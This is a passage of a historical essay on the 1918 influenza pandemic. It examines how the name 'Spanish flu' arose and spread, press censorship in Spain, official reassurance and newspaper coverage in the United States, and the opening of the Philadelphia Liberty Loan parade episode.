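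King Alfonso XIII, the prime minister and several cabinet members fell ill about a week after the first reports of the epidemic. Parliament postponed a debate on the previous summer's general strike because three leading politicians, including the former prime minister Eduardo Dato, were sick. *El Sol* reported a shortage of cabs and complained that traders were overcharging for lemons. *The Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19 in Spain* (Fuentes Codera and Font Masdeu, 2022) cites official figures that about 250,000 people had the disease on 1 June.

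On 7 June *El Sol* announced that the bacteriologist Ruiz Falcó had isolated Pfeiffer's bacillus, the supposed cause of influenza. The discovery seemed to settle what the disease was, and Davis found that newspaper coverage dropped sharply afterwards. The heavy reporting that helped link the disease to Spain had lasted a little over two weeks.

### What Spaniards called it

The song in *El Liberal*'s joke came from *La canción del olvido* ("The Song of Forgetting"), a zarzuela, or Spanish light opera, that ran in Madrid from 1 March until mid-June. "Soldier of Naples" became a popular name for the disease. Federico Romero, who co-wrote the words, later remarked that the serenade was as catchy as the illness, though less deadly. Cartoonists and advertisers adopted the name, and some doctors used it in articles.

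Davis sees more in it than a joke. The soldier of the title is a heartless seducer who reforms and, by implication, marries. In Davis's view, this gave Spaniards a familiar story with a happy ending when nobody knew how the epidemic would end. The reading is ingenious but very hard to test, since newspapers and cartoons do not record what their readers were thinking. *El Liberal*'s simpler reason was that everybody knew the tune and the singers were falling ill.

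Other names for the disease included "the three-day fever", "the cockroach" and, in Catalan, *la passa*, a popular term for stomach trouble, according to Fuentes Codera and Font Masdeu. Some Spaniards said "French flu" because they believed that French visitors had brought it to Madrid, according to Snopes' *How Did ‘Spanish Flu’ Get Its Name?* (2020). They were probably right about the route, though not the origin. Trilla and his co-authors think the disease most likely reached Spain from France, perhaps with the Spanish and Portuguese migrant workers who travelled back and forth by rail. Spanish newspapers used the term "Spanish flu" only when reporting on the epidemic abroad.

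### How the name travelled

Before the war, much of the Spanish press had relied on the French news agency Havas, which worked through a Spanish subsidiary, Fabra. By 1918 the British agency Reuters and the German agency Wolff were competing with it, so Madrid had good connections to newspapers on both sides. One wire to England announced "a strange form of disease of epidemic character". The French reports that Omari found appeared on 28 May.

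British doctors were discussing it within days. The *British Medical Journal* ran an editorial on 8 June, which *The Epidemic in Spain* (1918) summarises. The editors had heard of 700 deaths in ten days, and reasoned that if there were as many cases as people said, very few patients could be dying. If there were 250,000 cases, the official figure, 700 deaths would be fewer than three in a thousand, though the two numbers may not cover the same dates. The editors thought the disease clearly resembled influenza, but were puzzled that laboratories had failed to find the influenza bacillus and had instead reported a relative of the meningitis germ. They decided to wait for more information. *El Sol* had announced the day before the editorial appeared that the bacillus had been found.

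The editorial was about an epidemic in Spain, but before the end of June people in Britain were calling the disease "Spanish" wherever it appeared. Wilfred Owen did so on 24 June, in the letter about his battalion in Yorkshire. On 28 June an advertisement in *The Times*, reproduced in doc.surf's *Spanish flu*, recommended Formamint tablets for preventing "Spanish influenza". The manufacturer evidently expected readers to know the term.

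Both examples predate the one in *The flu that wasn't Spanish* (2018), an article by British government historians, which places the first reference to the "Spanish disease" in the *British Medical Journal* in August 1918. Science Friday's *The Origin Of The Name 'Spanish Flu'* credits *The Times* with popularizing the name. The newspaper may well have helped, but a young officer was already using the name casually in a letter to his mother, which suggests it was also spreading by word of mouth.

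The name reached American newspapers in early July. Tom Ewing, a historian who works with digitised newspapers, found a report on Spanish influenza in England in *The Sun* of 1 July. Two days later the *Evening Public Ledger* reported that 100,000 Germans had the disease. On 17 August the *New York Tribune* carried a warning from the city's health commissioner that ships in the harbour might have "Spanish grip" on board.

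Both July reports appeared in wartime America, one about an ally and the other about the enemy, so American editors could plainly write about influenza abroad. A report of 100,000 sick Germans may even have been good for morale. *Le Petit Méridional* had run a headline about German influenza at about the same time. A label that pointed to Spain suited such newspapers well because they did not have to worry about offending an ally or revealing an army's strength.

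By autumn the name was also in use among the Central Powers. *Circulars, Bulletins and Reports Issued from the Office of the Chief Surgeon*, a collection of US Army medical papers, includes a translated item from the Viennese *Neue Freie Presse* of 16 October, which reported 1,400 new cases of "Spanish Fever" in Budapest and 62 deaths in a single day. Austria-Hungary was still fighting when the newspaper, one of its leading titles, published these figures.

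### Why Spain looked sicker

An invented example shows how uneven reporting misleads people. Suppose that countries A and B each have 100,000 people ill with influenza. Country A reports 60 per cent of its cases and country B reports 5 per cent. A reader abroad sees 60,000 cases in A and 5,000 in B, and concludes that A is twelve times as sick. The general rule is:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (share reported in A ÷ share reported in B)

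Here the true ratio is 1, but the reported ratio is 60 divided by 5, or 12. The error can even reverse which country appears worse off. If B had three times as many patients as A, it would report 15,000 cases, and A would still appear to have four times as many as B. Correcting for this would require knowing both shares, which nobody did in 1918.

Censorship is only one possible reason for a figure as low as 5 per cent. In France that spring, doctors did not have to report influenza, and war news filled the papers. Under those conditions, a country could heavily under-report the disease without any official ordering it.

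Spain's epidemic was the first to attract wide attention in the foreign press, which helps explain the name "Spanish flu" in a way that case numbers alone do not. The Spanish king was among the patients, and his illness was news abroad even when the case figures were vague.

### How free the Spanish press was

Spain was neutral, but its press was not free. Lillo, in *Press/Journalism (Spain)*, writes that the government acted against articles and cartoons likely to offend the countries at war, often because the German ambassador had complained. During the strikes of 1916 and 1917 it brought back prior censorship. Editors left blank columns to show readers where the censor had cut, until the authorities banned the blanks. In August 1917 officials suspended some newspapers, and journalists who lived by selling articles became more careful. In the last year of the war officials used prior censorship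 as needed, often in one locality, to contain local conflicts.

Foreign governments also paid for influence over Spanish newspapers, many of which needed money because the price of paper and ink had soared. Germany regularly subsidised *ABC*, while France and Britain funded several papers that supported the Allies or came to support them. *El Liberal*, which was on the Allied side, reported the epidemic one day before *ABC* did, and both treated it as a mild nuisance. An epidemic in Madrid didn't embarrass Germany or France, so the propaganda war did little to keep it out of the newspapers.

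The government tightened the law that summer. On 8 July 1918 the official journal, the Gaceta de Madrid (1918), published an act against espionage and in defence of neutrality. Its main provisions on news were these:

- The government could ban any news that it considered contrary to Spain's neutrality or security.
- Anyone who used events abroad to spread news that might alarm or seriously worry Spaniards faced prison or a fine of 500 to 10,000 pesetas.
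- Ministers could introduce prior censorship of anything connected with the war, directly or indirectly.

The second provision went further than Britain's Regulation 27 in one respect, by making alarming news an offence, but it applied only to news of events abroad. An editor might have broken it with a frightening article about influenza in France, but probably not with one about Madrid. Lillo reports that the whole press protested and that the authorities prosecuted editors and cartoonists under the act.

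The act came into force on 9 July, too late to affect the name, which was already in print in London and New York. In May, censorship in Spain had been looser and less consistent, and nobody had a military reason to keep influenza out of the papers. *The flu that wasn't Spanish* fairly describes the Spanish press as not being under "the same level of censorship" as the press in the countries at war.

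Spanish officials also played down the disease once it became dangerous. In September, as the second wave spread, authorities told people to stay calm and trust in "well organised" health services. The governor of Barcelona called the situation there "satisfactory, for now". *El Diluvio*, a republican newspaper in the city, demanded the truth and accused officials and doctors of thinking it "more patriotic" to hide what was going on. Spain had no enemy to deceive and no soldiers at the front in the European war, yet its officials reassured the public much as French prefects did, so the war cannot be the only explanation for official reassurance in 1918. Spanish officials may have feared unrest, since food riots and strikes had been spreading for more than a year.

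### Spain's dead, and the Swiss comparison

The first wave was much milder in most of Spain than in other countries, but the pandemic as a whole was not. Some corrections of the name leave out this distinction. Science Friday, for instance, states that the epidemic was not nearly as bad in Spain as elsewhere. Trilla and his co-authors give official estimates of 147,114 influenza deaths in 1918, 21,235 in 1919 and 17,825 in 1920. Fuentes Codera and Font Masdeu put the toll for 1918 alone at about 270,000. The gap is probably the usual one between official counts and estimates of excess mortality.

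The higher estimates imply that about 1.2 per cent of the population died, three times the rate in Denmark, another neutral country. New America's *Down With the 'Spanish Flu'* (2018) cites a comparison in which Spain had a lower death rate than Italy and Portugal, and gives a European average of 1.1 per cent, slightly below the higher estimates for Spain.

Some Spaniards who objected to the name also understated the epidemic. Snopes cites a letter from Madrid, printed in an American medical bulletin and dated 1 October 1919, in which an official claimed that Spain's outbreak had been brief and had little impact. If the date is right, well over 100,000 Spaniards had already died.

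Spaniards also blamed foreigners. In the autumn, newspapers and doctors accused Portuguese soldiers and labourers of bringing the disease in from France, although Spanish workers were coming home along the same railway lines. The conservative newspaper *La Acción* called for foreigners to be kept out. A health inspector in Valladolid proposed that trains carrying the Portuguese should have tanks to sterilise their waste. By the time the government sent out a telegram barring Portuguese and other foreigners from entering, influenza had already spread throughout the country.

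Switzerland is a useful test of the idea that a neutral country got the blame because its newspapers could report the disease freely. Radivojevic, Puhan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reconstruction of the Discourse on Influenza During Pandemics Between 1889 and 1980* that the pandemic was Switzerland's worst demographic disaster of the twentieth century. The Swiss reported it openly. The US Army's medical papers quote a Basel health office figure of 3,237 cases in the week of 6 to 12 October, and a Zurich newspaper's report that the authorities in Berne had renewed a ban on all meetings. Swiss doctors discussed the disease too, and Radivojevic and colleagues counted 27 articles about it from 1918 and 79 from 1919 in the main journal they studied.

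Foreigners noticed, including the French prefect who had pointed to Switzerland in August, but the name "Swiss flu" never caught on, probably because the disease had been called "Spanish" since June. Open reporting allowed a neutral country to become linked with the disease, but Spain was also unlucky in having an early outbreak and a sick king.

### Where the disease began

The American government rejected the Spanish origin while the epidemic was still spreading. In a statement that Stetler dates to 28 September 1918, the US Public Health Service wrote that there was "no reason to believe that it originated in Spain". The statement carried the name of the Surgeon General, Rupert Blue, and the *Texas Medical Journal* reproduced it as *Bulletin of Spanish Influenza* (1918). It mentioned that some writers suspected the disease came from the East, and that German sources described it on the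 eastern front in the summer and autumn of 1917.

Newspapers across the country printed the statement in October, so many Americans could have read the correction. But Blue's office used the name "Spanish influenza" throughout, including in the opening question. It also said that America's first influenza epidemic, in 1647, had come from Valencia in Spain, which must have confused readers.

Scientists still disagree about where the virus first infected people. Many favour Kansas because of the outbreak at Camp Funston, although the disease may have begun somewhere other than where doctors first recorded it. Others point to New York, or to Etaples, which had an outbreak of deadly bronchitis in early 1917. 1914-1918-Online's *Influenza Pandemic* connects two of these theories by suggesting that the virus may have appeared first in the army camps, spread too poorly to cause an epidemic, and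 then changed among the millions of troops on the move before it surfaced in Kansas. New America cites a study of death rates that counts against any European origin, because deaths rose at nearly the same time in different countries instead of spreading from one to the others. The theory of a Chinese origin is almost as old as the pandemic. In January 1919, *Is It the Chinese Plague?* reported the view of an American army doctor, James Joseph King, that Chinese labourers had carried the disease to France. King suggested that influenza might be the same disease as the pneumonic plague of 1910 in northern China, because the two were alike. That argument failed once researchers had identified the influenza virus, since a bacterium causes plague, but some scientists still consider China a possible source on other grounds. Genetic work has not settled the question. According to *A year of terror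 and a century of reflection*, the virus seems to have come from one resembling those of birds, but its ancestry and home region remain unclear. Edwin Kilbourne, an expert on influenza vaccines, wrote in 2006 that the question might never be resolved.

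## The United States: official reassurance and the press in 1918

In October 1918, American newspapers printed Rupert Blue's statement about Spain and his advice on avoiding influenza. This is hard to reconcile with the best-known account of the American epidemic, John M. Barry's *The Great Influenza* (2004), in which Barry argues that officials lied about the disease to protect morale and newspapers helped them. He has a good case against some officials and editors, but a much weaker one against the press as a whole, because researchers have since measured newspaper coverage of the epidemic and found a great deal of it.

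### What Washington told the public

In the spring the federal government had little to hide, because almost nobody thought influenza mattered. Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Horrific 1918 Flu Spread Across America* describes how a country doctor, Loring Miner, alerted the US Public Health Service to a severe outbreak in Haskell County, Kansas, in January. Miner's report no longer exists. Early that year influenza also sickened more than 1,000 men at a Ford plant in Detroit and over a quarter of the prisoners at San Quentin in California. The disease drew little attention while the Allies were struggling to hold off the German offensive, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Most Terrifying Experience*.

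The War Department published weekly health reports on its training camps. Dicke (2014), in *Waiting for the Flu*, a study of American local newspapers, found that many papers printed these reports, usually without comment. In April several reports mentioned that influenza was epidemic in some southern camps and was leading to pneumonia. They also stressed how few men were dying, given the hundreds of thousands in training. The outbreak at Camp Funston put 1,100 soldiers in hospital and killed 38, but newspapers paid it little attention. Some writers suspect that concern for morale was the reason. Dicke thinks it more likely that editors saw little news in a short outbreak that did not visibly spread beyond the camp.

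Surgeon General Blue issued a public warning on 13 September. He had telegraphed the state health boards to ask whether their states had influenza, and he told the public that the disease struck faster and more violently than in past epidemics. He advised anyone who fell ill to go home, get into bed and call a doctor immediately. The Associated Press distributed the story, and a newspaper in Springfield, Missouri, printed it the next morning. Barry quotes a more soothing statement by Blue: "There is no cause for alarm if precautions are observed."

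Army news was just as mixed. On 24 September the same Springfield newspaper reported on page 1 that William Gorgas, the Army's surgeon general, was pleased with the health of the troops, and on page 2 that there was influenza in 25 training camps. Two days later the Army cancelled its next draft call, which would have brought 142,000 men into the camps from 7 October, and newspapers reported that influenza was the reason.

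Blue could not close schools or theatres himself, because that power belonged to states and cities. Early in October he urged local authorities to close public gathering places if the epidemic threatened them. His office also sent out the bulletin that rejected a Spanish origin. The Monmouth Herald (1918), an Oregon weekly, printed a version on 18 October that warned influenza would become widespread throughout the country if people did not take care, although it already was by then.

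In November the Public Health Service published national tables of cases and deaths. Its report of 22 November, *Epidemic Influenza* (1918), updated them from telegrams and letters. On 4 December the Service estimated that influenza and pneumonia had killed between 300,000 and 350,000 civilians since 15 September, and officials thought the figure conservative. The Lenoir News-Topic (1918), a North Carolina newspaper, put the estimate on its front page three days later and added that about 20,000 people had died in the camps. The fighting had ended by then, so the announcement is poor evidence of what officials would have released during the war.

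President Wilson never mentioned the epidemic in public. The New Republic contrasts his silence with the 195,000 Americans who died in October alone, and attributes it to his obsession with the war. That may be right, but the magazine cites no letter or order that would show his reasons. Americans also expected states and cities to deal with epidemics, so his silence does not necessarily mean he was hiding anything.

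### The troopships

Wilson did make one important decision about influenza in private. The Army was sending soldiers to France in crowded ships, where the disease spread quickly. The *Leviathan* left Hoboken, New Jersey, on 29 September, and by the end of the crossing about 2,000 people on board had fallen ill and some 90 had died. The Army's acting surgeon general, Charles Richard, advised against sending infected units overseas until the epidemic had passed through them.

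In early October Wilson asked General Peyton March, the Army's chief of staff, whether troop sailings should stop. March said no, arguing that doctors already removed sick men before boarding and that Germany, which was close to collapse, would take heart if it learned that American reinforcements had stopped. In his view, a soldier who died on the voyage had done as much for the country as one who died in France. Wilson accepted this, and the sailings continued.

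The details of the conversation come mainly from March's 1932 memoir, so the exact words are uncertain. But the government clearly and knowingly accepted more deaths from influenza to keep up the pressure on Germany, and March cared about how the enemy would interpret a pause in sailings. The decision is weak evidence about the freedom of the press, since the Army would have kept its sailings secret even if every soldier had been healthy.

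### German germs and poison gas

Fear of Germany also produced rumours about where the disease came from. On 30 May Philadelphia's *Evening Public Ledger* ran the headline "Blame U-Boats for Epidemic", and in July a Springfield newspaper mentioned a rumour that Germany had developed influenza to sicken the world. In September Philip Doane, the official responsible for health in the yards building merchant ships, suggested that German agents had landed from submarines and could have released the germs in theatres or other crowded places.

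Another rumour claimed that Army doctors and nurses had deliberately infected soldiers, and apparently also that the culprits had been shot at sunrise. A press article of the time, reprinted in *Out-Pouring of Lies* (2018), rejected the story. The writer pointed out that Germany and its allies were losing men to the same disease, and that the German general staff would have protected its own army first if it had known how. This argument was sensible, but the writer also called the rumour an attempt to break morale by exaggerating the enemy's powers, which was itself another suspicion of a German plot.

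The Public Health Service made better use of the war by invoking it to warn people about influenza. In a drawing from its autumn campaign, now often reproduced as a poster, it said that coughs and sneezes spread diseases and were "as dangerous as poison gas shells", and that influenza threatened war production. Gas was one of the most feared weapons of the war, so the comparison made the disease sound more frightening. This national-security framing, which treats a danger chiefly as a question of the country's strength against its rivals, helped to spread the warning.

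An editorial in The Bartlett Tribune and News (1918), a Texas newspaper, argued on 25 October that protecting public health was as clearly a federal duty as controlling the army and navy, because the nation's strength and very existence depended on it. The writer called the death toll terrible and hoped it would make the public recognize this.

### Barry's charge of lying

Barry begins his argument in Smithsonian Magazine with the government's attitude to truth. An adviser whose ideas inspired the Committee on Public Information, Wilson's propaganda office, had written that truth and falsehood were "arbitrary terms". The Sedition Act threatened critics of the government with prison, and official advertisements urged people to report anyone "who spreads pessimistic stories". Barry writes that in this atmosphere, public health officials determined to keep up morale "began to lie".

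Barry's examples include Blue's assurance and a nearly identical one from the health chief of Los Angeles. New York's health commissioner, Royal Copeland, declared that most people reported ill with influenza really had other bronchial diseases. Barry writes most fully about officials and editors in Philadelphia, where a bond parade went ahead despite doctors' warnings. He argues that such statements made the panic worse because people could see for themselves that they were false.

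A false or soothing statement is a lie only if the speaker knew better, and Barry shows that some officials were far more worried in private than the public statements suggested. Victor Vaughan, who ran the Army's communicable disease division, wrote that he feared civilisation could disappear within weeks if the epidemic kept accelerating. In August, a naval intelligence officer warned in a report stamped "Secret and Confidential" that the disease in Switzerland was really the black plague. The officer was wrong, so in this case secrecy kept a false alarm from the public.

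Neither man made any of the reassuring statements that Barry quotes. The article cites no private letter in which Blue or the Los Angeles official contradicted what he said in public. Both told people to take precautions, and Blue had already warned that the disease was unusually violent. They may have believed what they said, or they may have shared the view, also common among British doctors, that fear itself made people ill. It is fair to call their statements official reassurance, but Barry has not proved that they lied.

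Military doctors could also give their profession alarming forecasts. Lieutenant J. J. Keegan, a Boston physician and naval officer at the Chelsea Naval Hospital, predicted early on that the disease would cross the country. According to Barry's *Spanish Flu Strikes*, Keegan sent this warning to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

Part of Barry's evidence against the press comes from Arkansas. In October the hospital at Camp Pike admitted 8,000 soldiers in four days, and a doctor there described miles of corridors lined with double rows of cots. Seven miles away in Little Rock, the *Gazette* ran a headline calling Spanish influenza "plain la grippe—same old fever and chills". Barry doesn't date the headline. It was indefensible if it appeared during those four days, but many doctors would have agreed with it in mid-September.

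### The *Jefferson County Union*

Barry's best-known example of intimidation concerns the *Jefferson County Union*, a newspaper in Fort Atkinson, Wisconsin. In the usual account, the paper reported the truth about influenza on 27 September 1918, and the Army threatened it under the Sedition Act.

Scripps News' *Fake News And The 1918 Flu*, which draws on an interview with Barry, gives a somewhat different version. The publisher, Halbert L. Hoard, wrote an editorial criticising the military for not doing enough to save soldiers from the disease. Barry says the Army started to prosecute Hoard, but the case was dropped as the pandemic went on.

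The Sedition Act banned abusive language about the armed forces, so an editorial attacking the Army for neglecting its men could have led to a charge whatever they were dying of. A plain report of influenza cases gave a prosecutor much weaker grounds for a charge. The Army also had no power to prosecute a civilian publisher in an ordinary federal court, because that was the job of the Justice Department's attorneys. Barry's phrase may therefore mean only that an officer complained to those attorneys.

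Searches did not find the newspaper page, a court file, an army record or the source note in Barry's book, and Scripps News cites no document. The story is therefore weak evidence that the government punished newspapers for accurate reports of influenza. It could still be true, since the documents may well exist in an archive or a library.

A threat would certainly have been believable in Wisconsin. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Anti-German Hysteria in Wisconsin* describes patriots flooding the courts with accusations against their neighbours, usually for remarks about the war. According to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*, John Becker, a circuit judge in Monroe, received a year in prison for calling it "a rich man's war" and warning farmers about war taxes. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1920, but his career was ruined.

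Even so, other Wisconsin newspapers wrote about influenza. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *The Spanish flu sweeps across Wisconsin in 1918* collects September and October articles from Madison's *Capital Times* and a Wausau newspaper that describe frightened communities and advice to wear masks. If the Army did take action against Hoard, it was more likely because he criticized the military than because he wrote about influenza.

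### How much newspapers printed

Dicke searched about 170 digitised newspapers for pages containing the word "influenza". He found 13 such pages in September 1917 and 514 in September 1918. The monthly figures for 1918 follow the epidemic closely:

| Month in 1918 | Pages mentioning influenza |
|---|---|
| July | 109 |
| August | 52 |
| September | 514 |
| October | more than 4,500 |

The October figure averages about 26 pages per newspaper, although some were weeklies. It leaves out pages that used only "flu" or "grip", because Dicke did not search for those words. Editors had learned from earlier cholera and rabies scares that disease stories sold papers, so they had commercial reasons to cover the epidemic.

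Tom Ewing, who traced the arrival of the name "Spanish influenza" in American newspapers, led a larger project at Virginia Tech. *An Epidemiology of Information* (Ewing, Gad and colleagues, 2014) drew on more than 90 newspapers from two free online archives, one American and one Canadian. Its study of 16 dailies used almost 21,000 pages from 1918 and 1919 containing "influenza", "flu", "grippe" or "epidemic". A separate study of 24 weeklies found more than 1,000 pages for 1918.

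Such counts include much that is not news. *The Bismarck Tribune* in North Dakota ran a series of subscription advertisements that mentioned the flu, so the project's software dated the peak of the paper's influenza coverage to mid-November, although a manual search showed that it came in late October. The combined results for the dailies featured football prominently but did not include quarantine, even though many towns imposed quarantines and newspapers reported them.

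A page count also cannot show what editors left out. But a jump from 13 pages to 514 in the first full month of the deadly wave, and to thousands in the next, rules out a general ban on the subject. Dicke adds that newspapers mostly reported official case and death figures accurately. He concludes that there were probably few attempts to suppress or shape the news, but accepts that concern for morale may explain individual articles.

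#### Why readers did not act

Dicke mainly asks why people who read all this did so little. As a typical case, he studied Springfield, Missouri, a city of about 38,000 people with two daily newspapers. In the second half of September, these newspapers published more than three dozen reports on influenza. On September 26, one front page reported 5,000 more cases in the army camps and 155 deaths in a single day. Another story in the same issue reported over 1,000 deaths in New England in ten days.

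Hershel Martin's funeral took place the same day. Martin, a 26-year-old sailor from the city, had died of influenza at a naval training station near Chicago, and his family had delayed the service until his mother and brother could return from California. A large crowd attended. His widow was still recovering from what a newspaper called a severe cold "bordering on influenza". Around the end of the month, the county's doctors met and heard an after-dinner talk on diabetes. They had made no plans for an epidemic that would kill more than 250 people in the city within a month.

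Dicke calls the cause cognitive inertia, the tendency of old beliefs to stop people from seeing that circumstances have changed. Nearly every adult had seen influenza before and knew that it rarely killed healthy people. Typhoid and cholera, which were widely feared, had filled newspapers with anxious articles and demands for action. Dicke found only one editorial in the sample that called for preparations before influenza arrived. *The Ogden Standard* in Utah published it on 27 September, and later issues contain no sign that anyone acted on it.

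The theory of cognitive inertia explains the response of doctors in Springfield better than censorship does, since they could read the figures in the morning newspaper. But nobody can observe cognitive inertia directly, and Dicke infers it from the absence of letters and editorials about the epidemic. Official reassurance could also have reinforced it, because readers who already thought of influenza as a nuisance would easily have believed a health officer who told them not to worry. Dicke accepts that brief and contradictory reports were part of the problem.

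### The tone of the coverage

A newspaper can print a great deal about a disease and still make it sound harmless. Ewing and colleagues tried to measure this by training a computer program to label sentences by tone. They began with seven tones, including patriotic and humorous ones, but found too few examples of those two. They also merged "encouraging" with "reassuring" because their coders kept confusing the two. That left four labels:

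- alarmist: causes fear or panic, often by giving numbers of sick or dead
- warning: treats the situation as serious and tells readers what to do
- explanatory: gives information without much feeling
- reassuring: comforts readers or suggests that the danger is shrinking

A historian, a librarian and two specialists in rhetoric labelled about 300 sentences by hand. They measured how well they agreed with a statistic called kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

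kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The coders scored 0.47. If they would have agreed on 40 per cent of sentences by chance, for example, this score would mean they agreed on about 68 per cent.

The program, known as a naive Bayes classifier, learned from the labelled sentences how often each word appeared with each tone. It then scored a new sentence in this way:

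score for a tone = how common the tone is × how common each word in the sentence is within that tone

The method chose the tone with the highest score. It is called naive because it treats every word as independent of the others. On labelled sentences not used in training, it chose the same tone as the coders 72 per cent of the time.

Ewing and colleagues used the program on 723 sentences from eight weeklies, seven American and one Canadian. They also used it on about 150 sentences spoken by Copeland, New York's health commissioner, which the *New York Tribune* quoted between August and December.

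| Tone | Eight weeklies | Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | under 2% | 3.3% |
| Warning | 16% | 21.9% |
| Explanatory | 61% | 57.6% |
| Reassuring | 21% | 17.2% |

Warnings and alarmist sentences together never made up more than a quarter of a week's total. They peaked in the second week of October, in early November and in the first week of December, and reassuring sentences were most common in the same weeks. Editors may have tried to balance bad news with reassurance, although Ewing and colleagues note that weeks with more sentences might simply produce a more even mix.

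Copeland has a poor reputation among some historians. On 17 August, the day the *Tribune* carried his warning about infected ships, he said in a statement that the city's health department did not "feel any anxiety" about Spanish influenza and had thought it too unimportant for public discussion. More than 30,000 New Yorkers had died by the end of the year. In the tone results, all five of his alarmist sentences date from the first half of October, which suggests that he changed as the danger grew. This is evidence that he did not reassure the public throughout, but it does not excuse his August statement.

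The percentages should be treated with caution. The program tended to choose "explanatory" when a sentence was hard to classify, partly because the coders had given it far more examples of that tone. If the training sentences had contained the same mix as the weeklies, a program that always answered "explanatory" would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so the program's 72 per cent accuracy is only a modest improvement. The team had hoped to analyse whole newspapers, but computer scans of the old print were so garbled that people had to correct the text by hand.

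The choice of sentences matters even more, because Ewing and colleagues left out most obituaries and notices about people who were ill, which made up much of what weeklies printed about the epidemic. Readers could tell the epidemic was serious from the names of dead neighbours, even without an alarmist editorial.

Tone is also a poor guide to honesty. The program labelled the sentence "Quite a number of the victims have died" as explanatory, and an advertisement for cold tablets as reassuring. In one sentence, the *Iron County Record* of Utah accurately reported that many cases were very mild and that nobody could tell who would develop a deadly attack. The program labelled it explanatory, and the researchers agreed, though they could also see a case for reassuring, warning or alarmist. To find out whether newspapers misled their readers, researchers would have to compare each statement with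 what officials and editors knew when it was printed.

### When and where the news appeared

The timing of American coverage supports Barry better than its volume does. From June to August, most influenza stories were about other countries, and many treated the disease as a German misfortune, reporting that it was delaying the enemy's offensive and hurting German morale. American soldiers in Europe had influenza too. Heywood Broun, a reporter with the army in France, had written in January that it was "extremely prevalent" among them. But such remarks were rare and brief, and reporters paid far more attention to sickness in the German army. Wartime loyalties influenced which stories appeared, even if censors did not intervene.

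Small-town weeklies concentrated on influenza only once it arrived, although news of it elsewhere had been available for weeks. The *Colville Examiner* in Washington State reported cases progressively closer to home. On 28 September it mentioned influenza in the camps as the reason for the cancelled draft call. On 12 October it printed a warning from the state's health commissioner that the disease was spreading very rapidly in the east. A week later it carried two reports of local men ill in training camps, and on 26 October it reported a soldier's death at Camp Lewis, in the same state. None of these reports was false, but the early ones were easy to ignore.

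The placement of stories could also mislead readers. *The New Republic* compared big-city newspapers from 4 October. *The New York Times* filled its front page with the war and a warning about slow sales of government bonds. Its first article on influenza was on page 24, under a headline about the disease sweeping 43 states. The *New York Evening World* put its main influenza story, about alarm over 1,695 new cases, on page 15 next to a cornflakes advertisement showing a smiling baby.

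Both leading Boston newspapers covered influenza on the front page, in single columns below the war and the bond drive. The *Post* reported 191 deaths the previous day and called the situation grave. The *Globe* reported that cases were decreasing, based on a comparison of the day's deaths with those on the worst day earlier that week. A chart on page 9 of the same issue showed that deaths had risen almost every day since mid-September.

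*The New Republic* calls this self-censorship, arguing that editors who sounded too worried could expect to be accused of harming morale. That is plausible, but one day's newspapers are not enough to prove a motive. British troops had just broken through part of the Hindenburg Line, Germany's main defences in France, and Austria seemed ready to ask for peace. An editor with no fear of prosecution might have led with the same stories. The *Globe*'s subheading is harder to defend, because the paper's own chart contradicted it.

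Local newspapers could mislead in the same way. Lerch (2020), who compiled a diary of the epidemic from a newspaper in Champaign County, Illinois, quotes the 16 October headline "Epidemic shows signs of abating." Doctors told the newspaper that the worst had passed and that nearly all of the county's 400 to 500 patients were doing well. Further down, the same article reported that doctors and nurses were so scarce that 600 calls for nurses at one hospital had gone unanswered in a single day.

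## Philadelphia's Liberty Loan parade, September and October 1918

Barry uses Philadelphia to make his fullest case against officials and editors. On 28 September 1918, while influenza was spreading through the city, about 200,000 people watched a parade promoting government bonds. Some 12,000 Philadelphians died over the next five weeks. In the usual account, doctors begged the health director, Wilmer Krusen, to cancel the parade, editors refused to print their warnings, and the crowd turned a small outbreak into a catastrophe. Newspapers from that month support some parts of this account and contradict others.

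### From the navy yard to the city

The city had already dealt firmly with one infected ship. *Homefront Casualties* (Higgins, 2019) describes how the *City of Exeter* left Liverpool on 9 June with a few dozen sailors, who began falling ill within days. When the ship entered the Delaware River on 21 June, health officers quarantined it before it could dock. About a quarter of the two dozen men they sent to hospital died, but no outbreak followed. Higgins accepts that the quarantine may not explain this, since the virus may have already spread through the whole crew.

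The *Philadelphia Inquirer* also gave its readers some notice. One July headline reported that the Kaiser had the grippe, which probably amused people more than it worried them. But on 22 July, more than ten weeks before the city closed anything, the paper ran the headline "Fear New Epidemic May Reach Here". On 11 September it reported that influenza was gripping Boston.

By then the disease was in Philadelphia. Penn Nursing's *1918 Flu timeline* begins with the arrival of 300 sailors from Boston at the Philadelphia Navy Yard in early September. Nineteen sailors were ill by 11 September. Four days later 600 were ill, and the naval hospital had no beds left and had to send men to civilian hospitals. There may have been earlier cases, since doctors at the navy yard had noticed a few similar illnesses in the last week of August.

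On 14 September the *Evening Bulletin* ran the headline "Spanish Influenza Here" and printed the US Surgeon General's description of the symptoms. Stetler found that the health department promised in the same day's paper to isolate any cases and said there was "no fear of an epidemic". Three days later, five doctors and 14 nurses at a civilian hospital had influenza. On 18 September Krusen set aside 150 beds for the navy at the city's hospital for contagious diseases. According to *Philadelphia, Pennsylvania*, a history in the University of Michigan's Influenza Encyclopedia, he told residents they had nothing to fear as long as the sick were strictly isolated.

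The *Inquirer* of 19 September carried the headline "Krusen Not Alarmed". Its other headlines reported that 600 sailors had gone to local hospitals and that Camp Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, had 1,500 cases. Two sailors died in Philadelphia that day. On 20 September the *Inquirer* reported 853 cases at the navy yard, and the *Evening Bulletin* reported a third death and about 1,200 cases across the city.

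Krusen said that the first sailors had died of "old-fashioned influenza or grip". Barry treats this as one of his lies, but Krusen could well have believed it, since a respected laboratory was about to reach the same conclusion. On 20 September the *Evening Public Ledger* reported that Paul Lewis, of the University of Pennsylvania's Phipps Institute, had identified the germ as Pfeiffer's bacillus, the supposed cause of ordinary influenza. Lewis was wrong, but the newspaper announced that doctors now had "absolute knowledge" for their fight. It also warned that the disease was starting to look like an epidemic.

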